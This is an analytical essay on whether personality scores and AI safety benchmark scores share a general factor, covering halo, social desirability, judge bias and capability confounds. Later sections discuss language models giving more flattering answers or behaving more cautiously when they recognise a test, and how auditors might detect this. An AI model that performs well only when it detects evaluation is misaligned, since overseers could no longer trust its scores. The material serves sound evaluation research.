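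Studies that compare ratings from different raters have had mixed results, mostly unfavourable to a strong general factor. Some researchers have found a general factor across raters, but Riemann and Kandler (2010) and Danay and Ziegler (2011) did not. A meta-analysis by Chang, Connelly and Geeza (2012) found only weak support for one.

Another meta-analysis, published in 2013, combined self-ratings and ratings by others from 56 samples totaling 11,941 people. After correction for measurement error, correlations between self-ratings and others' ratings of the same trait ranged from 0.43 for neuroticism to 0.59 for extraversion. Most correlations between different raters' scores on different traits were below 0.15 and not statistically significant. These figures are closer to the first column of the table than to the second, though not zero. The general factor had a saturation of 0.21 and accounted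 for 3% to 16% of the variance that raters agreed on in each trait.

Van der Linden and colleagues think some of these analyses understate the general factor. They argue that studies such as Chang's and Riemann and Kandler's control for rater effects on each of the Big Five, which also removes the general factor because it is partly present in those traits. They prefer to calculate a general score from each rater's answers and correlate the two scores, and they report that studies doing this find substantial agreement between raters.

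The two general scores will correlate even if there is no general factor. In the first column of the table, the total of the five self-ratings and the total of the friend's five ratings each have a variance of 5 + 20 × 0.25 = 10. The covariance between the totals is 5 × 0.50 = 2.5, because the two raters agree about each separate trait, so the totals correlate at 0.25. With the real general factor in the second column, they would correlate at 0.75. Agreement on the general score is evidence for the factor only to the extent that it exceeds what agreement on the separate traits alone would produce.

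Their objection also has limited force against correcting for rater effects in general, because such a correction targets correlations within one rater's answers. If both raters could see a general trait, one rater's scores for calmness would still correlate with the other's scores for conscientiousness.

### Friends of one year and twenty

Raters who know someone well should be better at detecting a real general trait. The 2013 meta-analysis tested this by comparing raters who had known the person for different lengths of time. It used the correlation between two broader factors, *stability* (emotional stability, agreeableness and conscientiousness) and *plasticity* (extraversion and openness). A general factor implies that these two correlate.

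Stability and plasticity correlated at 0.54 among people who had known each other for about a year, and at 0.11, too small to rule out chance, among those who had known each other for 20 years. The general factor's saturation fell from 0.32 to 0.08, but self-ratings and others' ratings of the same trait agreed more closely when people had known each other longer. With time, raters seem to have learned more about each trait and stopped seeing the traits as one.

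One proposed explanation is that people who don't know someone well fill the gaps with a favourable picture of the typical person. This explanation is incomplete, because applying the same picture to everyone would raise all the ratings equally and create no correlation with self-ratings. The impression has to be more favourable for people who rate themselves highly. A defender of the trait view could say that making a good first impression is part of social effectiveness.

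The comparison also wasn't experimental, and it didn't follow the same pairs for 20 years. The people in the short acquaintances were younger, with a median age of about 20, and personality structure could differ with age. Raters may also see different sides of someone, so they can disagree without either being wrong. Even so, it is hard to see why a broad trait that affects nearly all social behaviour would be less visible to a spouse than to a new friend.

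The two broader factors survived these tests better than the general factor did. Replication Index's *When personality psychologists are high* (2019) describes a similar result from DeYoung (2006), who used several raters. He found strong evidence that a general evaluative bias contributes to the correlations between the Big Five, but some correlations across raters were still consistent with broader factors. In the 2013 data, however, the stability factor appeared in North American samples but not in European ones.

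### Evidence from behaviour

*Knowing What to Do in Social Situations* provides some of the better evidence that the general factor predicts behaviour outside questionnaires, which it shouldn't do if it were only a way of answering them. In the first of its two studies, 180 candidates at an assessment centre watched videos of social situations and indicated the appropriate response. Those with higher general scores did better, and others rated them higher on leadership skills. In the second, 153 psychology students responded to situations in front of a webcam, and the general factor was related to how they actually behaved.

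These results are hard to explain as just a way of filling in questionnaires. But a person who knows which response others will approve of can use that knowledge in a video test, on camera and on a questionnaire. The studies therefore show that high scorers have a real social skill, but not that they are calmer, kinder and more hard-working in everyday life, as they say they are on the questionnaire.

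Van der Linden and colleagues list other outcomes related to the factor, including supervisors' ratings of job performance, objectively measured delinquency and social status. Among the Tsimane, an indigenous people of Bolivia, men who scored higher on the general factor had more children. Supervisors' ratings could also reflect a halo effect, since a worker who presents himself well may impress his manager. A halo effect doesn't explain delinquency or the number of children as easily.

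Defenders also cite evidence from animals and personality disorders, as in *Establishing the Substantive Interpretation of the GFP* (Hengartner, van der Linden and Dunkel, 2017). Animals don't fill in questionnaires about themselves, so a general factor in animal personality couldn't come from self-flattering answers. But when humans rate the animals, halo effects are still possible.

The evidence on disorders can more easily support either view. Van der Linden and colleagues take the factor's link to a general factor of psychopathology as a sign of its clinical relevance. Schimmack found correlations of 0.88 and 0.94 between the halo factor in ordinary personality ratings and the general factors of two questionnaires on personality problems. He suspects that the same bias affects all of them, although he concedes that the evidence is not conclusive. A high correlation between two self-report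 measures can't show whether they share a trait or a way of answering.

### The trouble with lie scales

Researchers have long tried to measure bias directly with *social desirability scales*, also called lie scales. These ask about admirable but rare conduct, such as never having told a lie or never speaking badly of a friend. Someone who claims many of these virtues is presumably exaggerating. If the general factor remains after researchers statistically remove what it shares with the lie scale, it seems to be more than bias.

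The general factor of personality often remains after controlling for socially desirable answering. Rushton and Erdle (2010) reported this result. Dunkel and van der Linden (2014), in *Evidence for the general factor of personality as social-effectiveness*, combined several measures of the general factor into one composite and several measures of social effectiveness into another. After the same control, the two composites still shared more than half their variance, which corresponds to a correlation above 0.71.

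Anglim and colleagues note that lie scales have turned out to measure real traits as well as bias. An honest person with good manners will get a high score by telling the truth, so controlling for the scale removes part of what the researcher wants to study. The scale may also miss much of the bias, which would then remain after the control.

Suppose that a questionnaire's general score and a measure of social effectiveness are related only through bias, and that each correlates 0.70 with it. They will then correlate with each other at 0.49. If a lie scale correlates 0.60 with the bias, it will correlate 0.42 with both measures. Controlling for it leaves a correlation of

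(0.49 − 0.42²) / (1 − 0.42²) = 0.38

More than three-quarters of the correlation remains after controlling for the lie scale, although all of it comes from bias. If real social effectiveness rather than bias produced the same correlations with all three measures, every number would be the same. Controlling for a lie scale therefore doesn't show whether the factor is real, even if the correlation disappears.

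Ratings from other people avoid some of this difficulty. In *Self-report based general factor of personality as socially desirable responding*, Dunkel, van der Linden and colleagues (2016) predicted people's scores on the general factor from a rater-based measure of social effectiveness and measures of biased answering and positive self-evaluation. All three contributed, and social effectiveness often explained the largest share. This result is more useful than the 2014 one, but it also confirms that the self-reported factor is a mixture.

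### Job applicants

Job applicants have a reason to exaggerate, so they offer another way to study bias. Anglim and colleagues compared 1,613 applicants with 1,613 people of similar age and gender who answered the same 200 questions for research. The questionnaire measured honesty-humility and versions of the Big Five traits. The applicants scored higher by 1.06 standard deviations on agreeableness, 0.86 on honesty-humility and 0.77 on conscientiousness. When some participants later took another personality test only for research, the differences between the groups largely disappeared.

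Anglim and colleagues then fitted a bifactor model to the answers to individual questions, with a general evaluative factor alongside the six traits. Questions with more desirable answers loaded more heavily on the evaluative factor, which explained about two-thirds of the differences between applicants and non-applicants. The researchers concluded that the general factor of personality may come from how people react to the desirability of individual questions rather than from a trait above the Big Five.

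The applicants' results are good evidence that people can score higher on this factor when they have a reason to. The model's improved fit is weaker evidence because, as Anglim and colleagues acknowledge, a bifactor model inevitably moves some shared variance out of any higher trait and into its general factor. The pattern of loadings fits both a trait and a way of answering, since a socially effective person would also agree with more desirable statements because more of them would be true.

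*The Motivation and Opportunity for Socially Desirable Responding Does Not Alter the General Factor of Personality* reaches the opposite conclusion. The factor kept its structure among job applicants and in forced-choice questionnaires, where people have to choose between statements. If the statements are equally flattering, people have less room to exaggerate.

The two sets of findings are partly compatible. If all applicants raised their scores by the same amount, the averages would go up but the correlations would not change. A stable structure therefore doesn't rule out exaggeration, or a habitual bias that affects people just as much when nothing is at stake. The forced-choice result is harder for the bias account to explain, but how strong this evidence is depends on the scoring. If each point for one trait means one fewer for another, everyone ends up with the same total, and the method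 can't produce an ordinary general factor.

### Where the dispute stands

Neither side has persuaded the other. Van der Linden, Dunkel and Petrides reviewed the literature in *The General Factor of Personality (GFP) as social effectiveness* (2016) and concluded that a real trait is the most plausible explanation. Revelle was still unconvinced in 2024 and described factors in general as "convenient fictions" for organising correlations. Other researchers still use the general factor in new work, such as *The etiological relationship between the general factors of psychopathology and personality*, which follows twins from adolescence into young adulthood.

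The evidence from different raters deserves the most weight because the two explanations make different predictions about it. It suggests that the Big Five are much less closely connected than a single questionnaire makes them appear. But the meta-analyses of 2012 and 2013 are old, and they can't exclude a weak general trait. The questionnaire factor is probably not just bias, since behavioural studies suggest that people who score high on it handle social situations better.

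It is also unclear how general the remaining factor is. Among people in the 2013 meta-analysis who had known each other for many years, it accounted for 28% of the variance in neuroticism and at most 3% in any of the other four traits. *The Relationship Between Trait Emotional Intelligence and Personality* reports a correlation of −0.86 between the general factor and neuroticism in self-reports, and suggests that the factor is basically the absence of neurotic tendencies. Much of what defenders call social effectiveness may therefore be emotional stability, which the Big Five already include.

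## What could act like social desirability in AI safety scores?

People who fill in a personality questionnaire rate their own behaviour. In most alignment tests, one language model produces the responses and another, the judge, scores them. Either model could make otherwise unrelated scores rise together. The tested model might behave better whenever a prompt looks like a test, as job applicants do when they are being assessed, or the judge might score some models' responses too generously across the board, as a friend might when rating someone they think well of. Disguising the test could address only the first problem, and changing the judge only the second.

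### Flattering answers to questionnaires

Language models do shift towards flattering answers on the questionnaires that psychologists give to people. Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, gave 100 Big Five questions to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. They put between one and 20 questions in each prompt and started a new session for every batch, so a model couldn't see earlier questions. A single question gives little away, but 20 together are obviously a personality test. GPT-4's average answers, on a scale from 1 to 5, became more desirable on every trait:

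| Trait | One question at a time | 20 at a time | Change in human standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 | +1.40 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 | +1.42 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 | +0.89 |
| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 | +1.20 |
| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 | −1.11 |

Recognising the test seems to matter more than the number of questions. GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 could tell more than 90% of the time that five random questions came from a personality survey. When the researchers announced the survey and asked only one question, the answers shifted about as much as when they asked five questions without announcing it. A habit of agreeing with everything explains at most part of the shift. GPT-4's shift fell from 1.22 to 0.54 standard deviations when the researchers reworded every question so that agreeing lowered the score.

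An equal shift in every model wouldn't create correlations, but these shifts were very uneven. Between one and ten questions, the shift was 0.18 standard deviations for Llama 2, 0.98 for Llama 3 and 1.06 for GPT-4. Across the eight models, the shifts had a standard deviation of about 0.32. Suppose the models' undistorted scores on each trait also had a standard deviation of 0.32 and were unrelated across traits. If each model shifted equally on all five traits, any two traits would correlate at

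0.32² / (0.32² + 0.32²) = 0.50

If the models' true differences on each trait were twice as large, the correlation would be only 0.20. Uneven exaggeration can therefore produce a sizeable general factor, but mainly among models that are otherwise similar.

Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, tested nine newer models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model played 50 invented characters with known Big Five profiles and was told either to answer honestly or to make the best possible impression. On ordinary rating scales, the instruction to impress moved scores on all five traits in the desirable direction in all nine models, and all 45 shifts were statistically significant.

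The researchers then had the models compare pairs of statements that described different traits but were about equally desirable, and scored the answers with a method that doesn't force every respondent to the same total. Only four of the 45 shifts were still significant. The pairs recovered the characters' profiles less accurately than the rating scales did, perhaps partly because the pairs gave 30 answers instead of 60. This experiment shows that models can give more flattering answers on all five traits at once when asked to, but it doesn't show how much they do so without being asked.

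With people, researchers can also reduce social desirability by disguising what a study is about. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (Weeber, Hinz and colleagues, 2026) tried this on eleven language models and about 500 people per task. Respondents judged short descriptions of invented people that varied in several details at once, so someone deciding whether a wage was fair might not notice that the study was about gender or nationality. When asked how close they could imagine being to someone, people gave lower ratings to Muslims and to people from mainly Muslim countries. Some models did the reverse and rated Syrians above Poles and Ukrainians. These effects were strongest in models trained to follow instructions, but negative biases towards marginalised groups remained on less explicit tests.

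Weeber and colleagues suspect that naming a marginalised group is enough to trigger socially desirable behaviour learned in training. If so, a model could give the approved answer without recognising that it was being tested. That answer may still reflect how the model behaves in real use, since a model that treats Syrians well whenever a prompt mentions nationality would presumably also do so when a real landlord mentioned it. The score would mislead us mainly about cases where only a name or a dialect hints at someone's background.

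### Does recognising a test raise every safety score?

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Questionnaires are easy to recognise, and they collect descriptions of behaviour rather than behaviour itself, so the results above may not carry over to safety tests. But something similar could happen in safety tests if some models recognise them more often than others, or change their behaviour more when they do. Those models' scores for honesty, privacy and accepting shutdown could then all rise together.

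Petrova and Burden tried to make their scenarios realistic and had 100 people rate a sample of 100. The sample averaged 4.10 out of 5 for realism, with the lowest marks for plausibility (3.86). However, a scenario that people find realistic may still contain cues that a model associates with tests.

One of their 37 behaviours, evaluation awareness, covers whether a model behaves appropriately when it knows about a test. All 24 models scored at least 4.40 on it, and its loading on the general factor was low. The score measures conduct in a few scenarios about testing, not how often a model recognises the other scenarios as tests, so these results don't show that recognising tests has little to do with the factor. A model that was on its best behaviour throughout would pass these scenarios too.

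Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measured how far scores moved when they told models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. On 196 HarmBench questions, the models' estimated ability rose by a median of 1.69 units, and by as much as 3.94, when the instruction applied to every question. A rise of 1.69 would increase a model's chance of answering safely from 50% to 84% on a question with a discrimination of 1. But the models were told to be cautious and also told that they were being tested, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of recognizing a test. HarmBench also rewards refusals, so the gain may just reflect blanket caution.

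The experiment was designed to test whether an auditor could detect such behaviour from the answers alone. The researchers looked for unlikely patterns, such as a model failing easy questions and passing hard ones, and set the threshold so that they would wrongly flag 10% of ordinary models. They caught 90% of the runs in which a model was extra cautious about one category of harm, and 97% of those in which a particular phrase triggered the caution. When a model was extra cautious on every question, they caught only 35%.

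A model that responds more cautiously to every question than it normally does looks just like a safer model. Comparing its estimated ability with an earlier measurement detected 84% of the runs with this uniform caution, but the comparison requires a record of how the model normally behaves.

To find out whether recognising a test raises all safety scores together, researchers would need to run the same scenarios on the same models with and without that recognition suppressed. They could suppress it by making the scenarios look more like ordinary use, or by altering the model's internal activity while it responds. Altering internal activity might also damage unrelated abilities, so the comparison should include an alteration of similar size that is unrelated to recognising tests.

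Each model's drop would matter more than the average drop. If scores fell for many behaviours, and fell most in the models with the highest general scores, recognition would explain part of the general factor.

### Can one judge's impression affect 37 behaviours?

A halo effect would be less direct here than in personality ratings, because Petrova and Burden test only one behaviour in each scenario. Their judge, Claude Opus 4.5, doesn't mark the same transcript for both honesty and corrigibility, so a good impression of a model's honesty can't directly raise its mark for corrigibility. But a model's writing style probably stays similar across scenarios. If the judge gives higher marks to long, careful or warm responses, models that write this way will gain on all 37 behaviours. Petrova and Burden cite Zheng and colleagues (2023), who found that judge models favour longer answers and tend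 to favour models from their own family.

To validate the judge, Petrova and Burden had five people rate each of 50 transcripts. The judge's scores correlated at 0.84 with the people's average scores and differed from them by 0.54 points on average. The people and the judge also recorded which of the listed good behaviours and failures they saw in each transcript. Petrova and Burden compared the judge's selections with those made by most of the people using F1, which ranges from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. F1 was 0.69 for the good behaviours but only 0.11 for the failures.

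The judge and the people therefore largely agreed on how good a response was, but hardly at all on what was wrong with it. We would expect this if the judge's marks reflected an overall impression more than the specific criteria. But only eight of the 50 transcripts were clear failures, so there may have been few failures to agree on, and a handful of mismatches can then bring F1 close to zero. Petrova and Burden mention ambiguous criteria and the rating interface as other possible causes. They report how well people agreed with one another on the scores, but not on the failures. If people rarely chose the same failures, the judge's poor agreement with them would be weak evidence of halo.

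The correlation of 0.84 doesn't rule out halo either, because people are prone to it too. If both the judge and the human raters give higher scores to confident, well-organised responses, their scores will correlate more strongly. Models that write this way would also score higher on many behaviours. Each behaviour has about 24 scenarios on average, so random marking errors mostly cancel out, but adding scenarios wouldn't remove an error that favours one model's style.

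Still, halo is unlikely to be the whole explanation unless people share much of it. If the 37 behaviours were otherwise unrelated, halo would have to account for 54% of the variance in every behaviour's scores to produce the mean correlation of 0.54. The judge's scores correlate at 0.84 with people's, so the two share 71% of their variance, which leaves 29% for everything peculiar to the judge. The 54% and 29% aren't strictly comparable, because the 50 transcripts come from different scenarios as well as different models, but the gap is large.

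Petrova and Burden also had GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro score about 450 transcripts. Their scores correlated with the Claude judge's at 0.77 and 0.72, although GPT-5.2 was harsher by 0.63 points on average. The Claude judge rated Claude models 0.34 points higher than other models, while GPT-5.2 and Gemini rated them 0.39 and 0.35 points higher. This is good evidence that the Claude judge doesn't favour its own family. All three judges could still share a bias towards Claude's style, although Petrova and Burden think the result rules out such a bias. They acknowledge elsewhere that judge models may share blind spots.

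They didn't repeat the factor analysis with the other judges' scores, and 450 transcripts would have been far too few. The analysis needs an average score for each of 24 models on each of 37 behaviours. That makes 888 averages, or about two for every transcript. The full benchmark produces nearly 22,000 transcripts.

### Same concept or same format?

If a test's scoring format affects its results, tests that share a format should correlate even when they measure different things. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, checked this by adapting the multi-trait, multi-method design from personality research. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of safety and 17 of capability. They dropped four benchmarks that barely separated the best models from the middling ones and four whose rankings seemed to depend on how models formatted their answers. They labelled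 each benchmark with the concept it was meant to measure, such as reasoning, refusal or bias, and correlated the benchmarks' rankings of the models.

Two tests of the same concept should rank models similarly. The capability tests generally did, but the safety tests often didn't. Among tests of refusal, bias and detecting unsafe content, many correlations were close to zero or negative. The mean correlation between tests of the same concept was 0.29 higher for capability than for safety. Refusal tests had an average correlation of −0.42 with over-refusal tests, which reward answering harmless requests. HarmBench and OR-Bench-Hard had a similar correlation in the eight-benchmark study.

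The researchers also hid a fifth of the models' answers and tried to predict them, using either one shared trait for a pair of benchmarks or a separate trait for each benchmark. On a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1, separate traits improved the predictions by 0.012 for pairs of capability tests with the same label and by 0.032 for pairs of safety tests. Desai and colleagues don't conclude that the safety tests are badly made, since a concept such as bias may cover several distinct things.

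The bias tests provide the most direct evidence that format matters. Several benchmarks measure both racial and gender bias, so a model's gender score on one should resemble its gender score on another. But race and gender scores from the same benchmark were far more alike, with a mean correlation 0.72 higher than that of scores for the same type of bias on different benchmarks. Models that are biased about race may well be biased about gender too, but that would also produce high correlations between benchmarks.

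Desai and colleagues then took the tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal and used a regression to predict how strongly two benchmarks would correlate. The predictors were whether they shared a concept and whether they shared a scoring format. The coefficients depended on how finely the researchers divided the formats:

| Formats distinguished | Effect of shared format | Effect of shared concept |
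|---|---|---|
| Judge model, or anything else | 0.526 | −0.058 |
| Judge model, exact match, or multiple choice | 0.275 | 0.138 |

This regression can't clearly separate the effect of using a judge model from the effect of the concept tested, although the first row seems to show that the judge model matters a great deal and the concept not at all. Every benchmark in the study that used a judge model was a safety test. In this regression, the judged tests were all refusal tests, and the reasoning and comprehension tests all used other formats, so dividing the tests by format came close to dividing them into refusal and capability.

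This can produce a large format effect even if the judges make no errors. Suppose three reasoning tests and three comprehension tests all correlate with one another at 0.6. Three refusal tests, the only ones that use a judge model, also correlate with one another at 0.6 but with the other six at only 0.1. The regression would then give shared format a coefficient of 0.5 and shared concept a coefficient of zero. Sharing a concept adds nothing here because a reasoning test correlates as strongly with a comprehension test as with another reasoning test. Desai and colleagues found a similar pattern in the real data, where capability tests with different labels generally correlated as strongly as those with the same label.

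The second row is less vulnerable to this problem because it also separates formats among the capability tests. There, shared concept has only half the effect of shared format. The multiple-choice version of SG-Bench's refusal test also grouped with other multiple-choice tests instead of with the judged refusal tests. This looks like a format effect, though choosing an option from a list may be a different behaviour from writing a refusal.

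A single judge's halo effect can't explain these results, because the benchmarks used several judge models. When Desai and colleagues replaced their default judge, Qwen3-30B, with Llama-3.3-70B on four benchmarks, the difference between the two coefficients in the first row was still 0.58. If scoring format makes tests more alike, the cause is probably something common to judge models in general or to free written responses. The difference also isn't limited to older models, since it was 0.43 for models released before October 2024 and 0.84 for later ones.

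Petrova and Burden used the same judge and marking scale for all 37 behaviours. If sharing a judge and scale adds to the correlation between two behaviours, it could do so for all 666 pairs.

### Three factors, three ways of scoring

Scoring method may also have shaped the three factors that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found. The refusal factor lines up with scoring by judge models, the contextual harm factor with string matching, and the truthfulness factor with other methods. This interpretation is based on their list of benchmarks, and they don't discuss the overlap.

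The match between the factors and the scoring methods is unlikely to be pure coincidence. A random division of the eight benchmarks into a group of four and two pairs would have a 1 in 210 chance of matching the scoring methods exactly. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because the pattern was noticed only after the factors were known and the two truthfulness benchmarks don't really share a method. Benchmark designers also choose scoring methods to suit the content, so a real difference in content could produce the same match.

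Method variance would explain the contextual-harm factor fairly well. String matching looks for set phrases, so a model that refuses in unusual words could lose points on both AdvBench and the test of context-dependent harm. This might explain their odd pairing. But the contextual-harm and refusal factors correlate at 0.65, so the two kinds of scorer still measure much of the same behaviour.

The truthfulness factor is harder to explain this way. TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer correlate at 0.52 even though one is scored by text similarity and the other by a classifier, so a shared scorer can't explain the correlation.

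### How to separate the explanations

Researchers could test for halo by having several judges score the same transcripts, then correlating one judge's scores for a trait such as honesty with another judge's scores for a different trait, such as corrigibility. If the general factor comes from one judge's impressions, these correlations should be much lower than those within a single judge. Random disagreement between judges would lower them only slightly, because it mostly averages out over many scenarios. Judge models may share biases, so one set of scores should come from people.

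Rescoring can't detect good behaviour that a model puts on for the test, because every judge sees the same performance. Researchers would therefore also need to test each behaviour in several formats. They could test honesty in a conversation that a judge model marks, in multiple-choice questions, and in a task where a program checks the model's report of its work against a log of what it did. Comparing honesty in one format with corrigibility in another would remove much of what the scores share only because of the method. The possible sources of the correlations between behaviours predict different results:

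| Source of the correlations | Different judges, same transcripts | Different formats and scorers | Recognition suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge's impression of each model | mostly disappear | mostly disappear | remain |
| A taste that all judge models share | remain | disappear where a program does the scoring | remain |
| Better behaviour when a model recognises a test | remain | shrink if some formats hide the test | shrink |
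| Something the behaviours really share | remain | remain | remain |

Changing the format will weaken even real correlations, because each format requires its own skills. Researchers should therefore compare correlations across formats between different behaviours with those for the same behaviour. If honesty in conversation correlated at only 0.20 with honesty in the logged task, a correlation of 0.15 between honesty in conversation and corrigibility in the logged task would be evidence for a strong general factor.

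## Is a general safety factor just general capability?

Even if neither the judge nor the recognition of tests explained why safety scores rise together, the cause might be capability rather than alignment. Many safety scenarios also require ability. A model can't stand by its criticism of a bad business plan unless it can tell that the plan is bad, and it can't refuse a disguised request for a weapon unless it recognises the request. More capable models might therefore score higher on many behaviours without being better aligned. Capability is an obvious candidate because capability scores have a strong general factor of their own.

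### The general factor in capability scores

In an early large study, *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2024) analyzed models' scores on 12 tests of mathematics, knowledge, reading and reasoning. Because many models in the public repository they used are slight variants of one another, they cut the 3,862 models down to 591 reasonably distinct ones. All the correlations between tests were positive, with a mean of 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for human intelligence tests. The general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance.

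Some of that extra strength comes from the tests. A model can answer thousands of questions without getting tired, so its scores contain less noise than a person's. The battery was also narrow, with no spatial tests and three knowledge tests that correlated at 0.98 or 0.99, which makes them almost one test. When Ilić and Gignac used only the six shortest tests, the mean correlation fell to 0.63. A single factor also fit the data poorly, and the fit improved when they added a smaller factor for knowledge and reading.

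They left open whether the general factor reflects intelligence or achievement. On the view they discuss, intelligence requires solving problems that are new to the solver. A model's training data, drawn from much of the internet, may include many similar questions, so good results on all 12 tests could just show that the model has learned a lot. Safety scores raise the same doubt, since a model may have been trained on the familiar kinds of dilemma and behave quite differently in an unfamiliar one.

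*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) found three factors instead of one in the scores of 29 models, most of them from the GPT-3 era, on 27 tasks. The factors were reasoning, comprehension and the prediction of text, and together they explained 82% of the variance. Their correlations ranged from 0.22 to 0.51, so a general factor could still underlie all three. The factor solution fit the data poorly (an RMSEA of 0.26), as one might expect with so few models. Models tuned to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning but worse at predicting text. If the tuning caused both differences, a single change in training can push two positively correlated abilities in opposite directions.

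A newer analysis supported a single factor. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variance in 156 models' scores on ten widely used benchmarks. Every benchmark loaded above 0.76. They attribute this partly to a fault in the benchmarks, many of which seem to measure the same thing. One of their own tests, a visual version of Raven's matrices, correlated at only 0.09 with the average of the standard benchmarks. That test was run on ten models at most, but the result suggests that the factor may not extend much beyond the usual benchmarks.

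### Size, data and release date

The factor could largely measure model size. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that size predicts performance so strongly that the factors researchers extract from benchmark scores are often just proxies for it. Psychologists' factor models don't include such a variable, because people don't differ a thousandfold in scale. Kearns fitted a model in which size influences capabilities, and capabilities plus measurement error produce the scores. It fit better than an ordinary factor model, and the dominant factor disappeared.

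Other studies suggest a looser connection. In Ilić and Gignac's data, the general factor correlated at 0.54 with the number of parameters, the values a model adjusts during training, so parameter count explained 29% of the factor's variance. Scores rose steeply up to about 10 billion parameters and slowly after that, so a linear correlation understates the relation, but the rank correlation was still only 0.62. Parameter counts also don't reflect the amount or quality of the training data, so size and data together could explain much more of the variance.

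A general factor could also reflect when models were released. Developers build each model to beat earlier ones, train on overlapping collections of internet text, and aim at benchmarks they already know. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) points out that early models are therefore bad at everything and late ones good at everything, which would make even unrelated skills correlate. Among 19 models with scores on all five of the paper's core benchmarks, the first component explained 90% of the variance. The share fell to 77% after Krakauer subtracted from each score what steady improvement over time would predict. So shared progress inflates the factor but doesn't create all of it. Differences in model size could still explain what remains, since developers release small and large models at the same time.

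Krakauer counts the positive correlations inconsistently. In the abstract, he reports 28 among eight benchmarks, which is the correct number of pairs. In the main text, he gives the same number for six benchmarks, but six have only 15 pairs, as he says in his chart caption. The mix-up matters a little because the six are less uniformly correlated. The lowest correlation among the eight is 0.42, but the six include one of 0.04, between a coding test and a hard test of general knowledge.

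The evidence for the "fall" in Krakauer's title is weaker than the evidence for the rise. On four benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variance among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% in the next six months, and 64% after that. Krakauer thinks this happened because developers began to specialise, for example in models that reason at length before answering. But the last period contains only four models, which can produce at most three components. Even if their scores were unrelated, the first component would explain at least a third of the variance, and usually much more.

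The earlier decline also depends on very few models. On five benchmarks, with seven models in each period, the share fell from 92% to 77%, which implies mean correlations of about 0.90 and 0.71. With so few models, a difference that large could easily arise by chance. Specialisation is a plausible explanation, but these data are only weak evidence for it.

### How much of the alignment factor is capability?

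The concern that safety scores may reflect general capability predates the general alignment factor. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, credit Ren and colleagues' *Safetywashing* (2024) with showing that apparent progress on safety can be entangled with general capability. A developer could then present an ordinary gain in capability as a gain in safety. In Burnell's data, TruthfulQA and the social bias test BBQ both loaded at about 1 on the reasoning factor, alongside mathematics problems. Burnell and colleagues suggest that both tests require a model to reason its way past a tempting wrong answer. Among those older models, better scores for truthfulness or fairness may mostly have reflected better reasoning.

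Petrova and Burden compared their general alignment factor with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many capability benchmarks into one score. They reported a correlation of 0.72 across 19 models, so the factor and the index share about half their variance (0.72² ≈ 0.52).

That sounds like a lot, but it leaves room for a general factor that isn't capability. Suppose that one factor produces all the correlations between the 37 behaviours and that every behaviour has the same loading. To give the observed mean correlation of 0.54, each loading must be √0.54, or 0.735. Suppose also that capability is related to the behaviours only through this factor. Each behaviour then correlates with capability at 0.735 × 0.72 = 0.53. Adjusting for capability, with the same formula as for lie scales, leaves a correlation between any two behaviours of

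(0.54 − 0.53²) / (1 − 0.53²) = 0.36

On these assumptions, capability accounts for about a third of the mean correlation. The first component would still explain 38% of the variance, and Cronbach's alpha would be 0.95.

The result depends on a correlation of 0.72 estimated from 19 models, which has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.39 to 0.88 even if we treat models from the same developer as independent. Across that interval, the correlation left after the adjustment ranges from 0.50 down to 0.21. The calculation also assumes that the relations are linear, that the 19 models resemble the full 24, and that the index measures capability perfectly. If the index correlated at 0.9 with true capability, the adjusted figure would be 0.30.

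The most doubtful assumption is that capability affects behaviour only through the factor. Capability may directly improve some behaviours and worsen others, in which case adjusting for it can raise the correlation between two scores. If capability correlated at 0.5 with one safety score and at −0.5 with another, and the two scores were uncorrelated, adjusting for capability would raise their correlation from 0 to 0.33. To learn whether the 0.36 is realistic, researchers would need to know how capability relates to each behaviour.

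### When weakness looks like safety

In their audit, Wang and colleagues found that the relation between capability and safety scores can be positive or negative. They ran up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 on existing safety benchmarks for agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. Three of the benchmarks covered most of the models. In R-Judge, a model labels records of an agent's actions as safe or unsafe. InjecAgent tests whether an agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads, and AgentHarm tests whether it carries out harmful tasks.

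The three benchmarks didn't form a positive manifold. R-Judge correlated at 0.30 with InjecAgent and 0.02 with AgentHarm, and InjecAgent correlated at −0.33 with AgentHarm. The audit gives a higher median correlation between benchmarks, 0.22, but that figure seems to include two capability tests, MMLU (many school and university subjects) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions).

Parallel analysis of all five scores kept no factor, but this result depended on the type of correlation used. The team used rank correlations, which gave a first eigenvalue of about 2.0. Ordinary correlations gave about 2.4, which would apparently have passed the reported threshold of 2.18. In both versions, AgentHarm loaded in the opposite direction to the other four tests, so even a component that passed would not have been a general factor of safety.

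AgentHarm's scoring may help explain its odd position. The benchmark measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so an agent that tries to do harm and fails gets credit for safety. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the weakest models on GPQA, had the best AgentHarm score of the 18 models that completed all three benchmarks. It also labelled 96% of R-Judge's harmless records as unsafe, so it may have refused many of AgentHarm's harmful tasks, but a weak agent can get a good score without refusing any.

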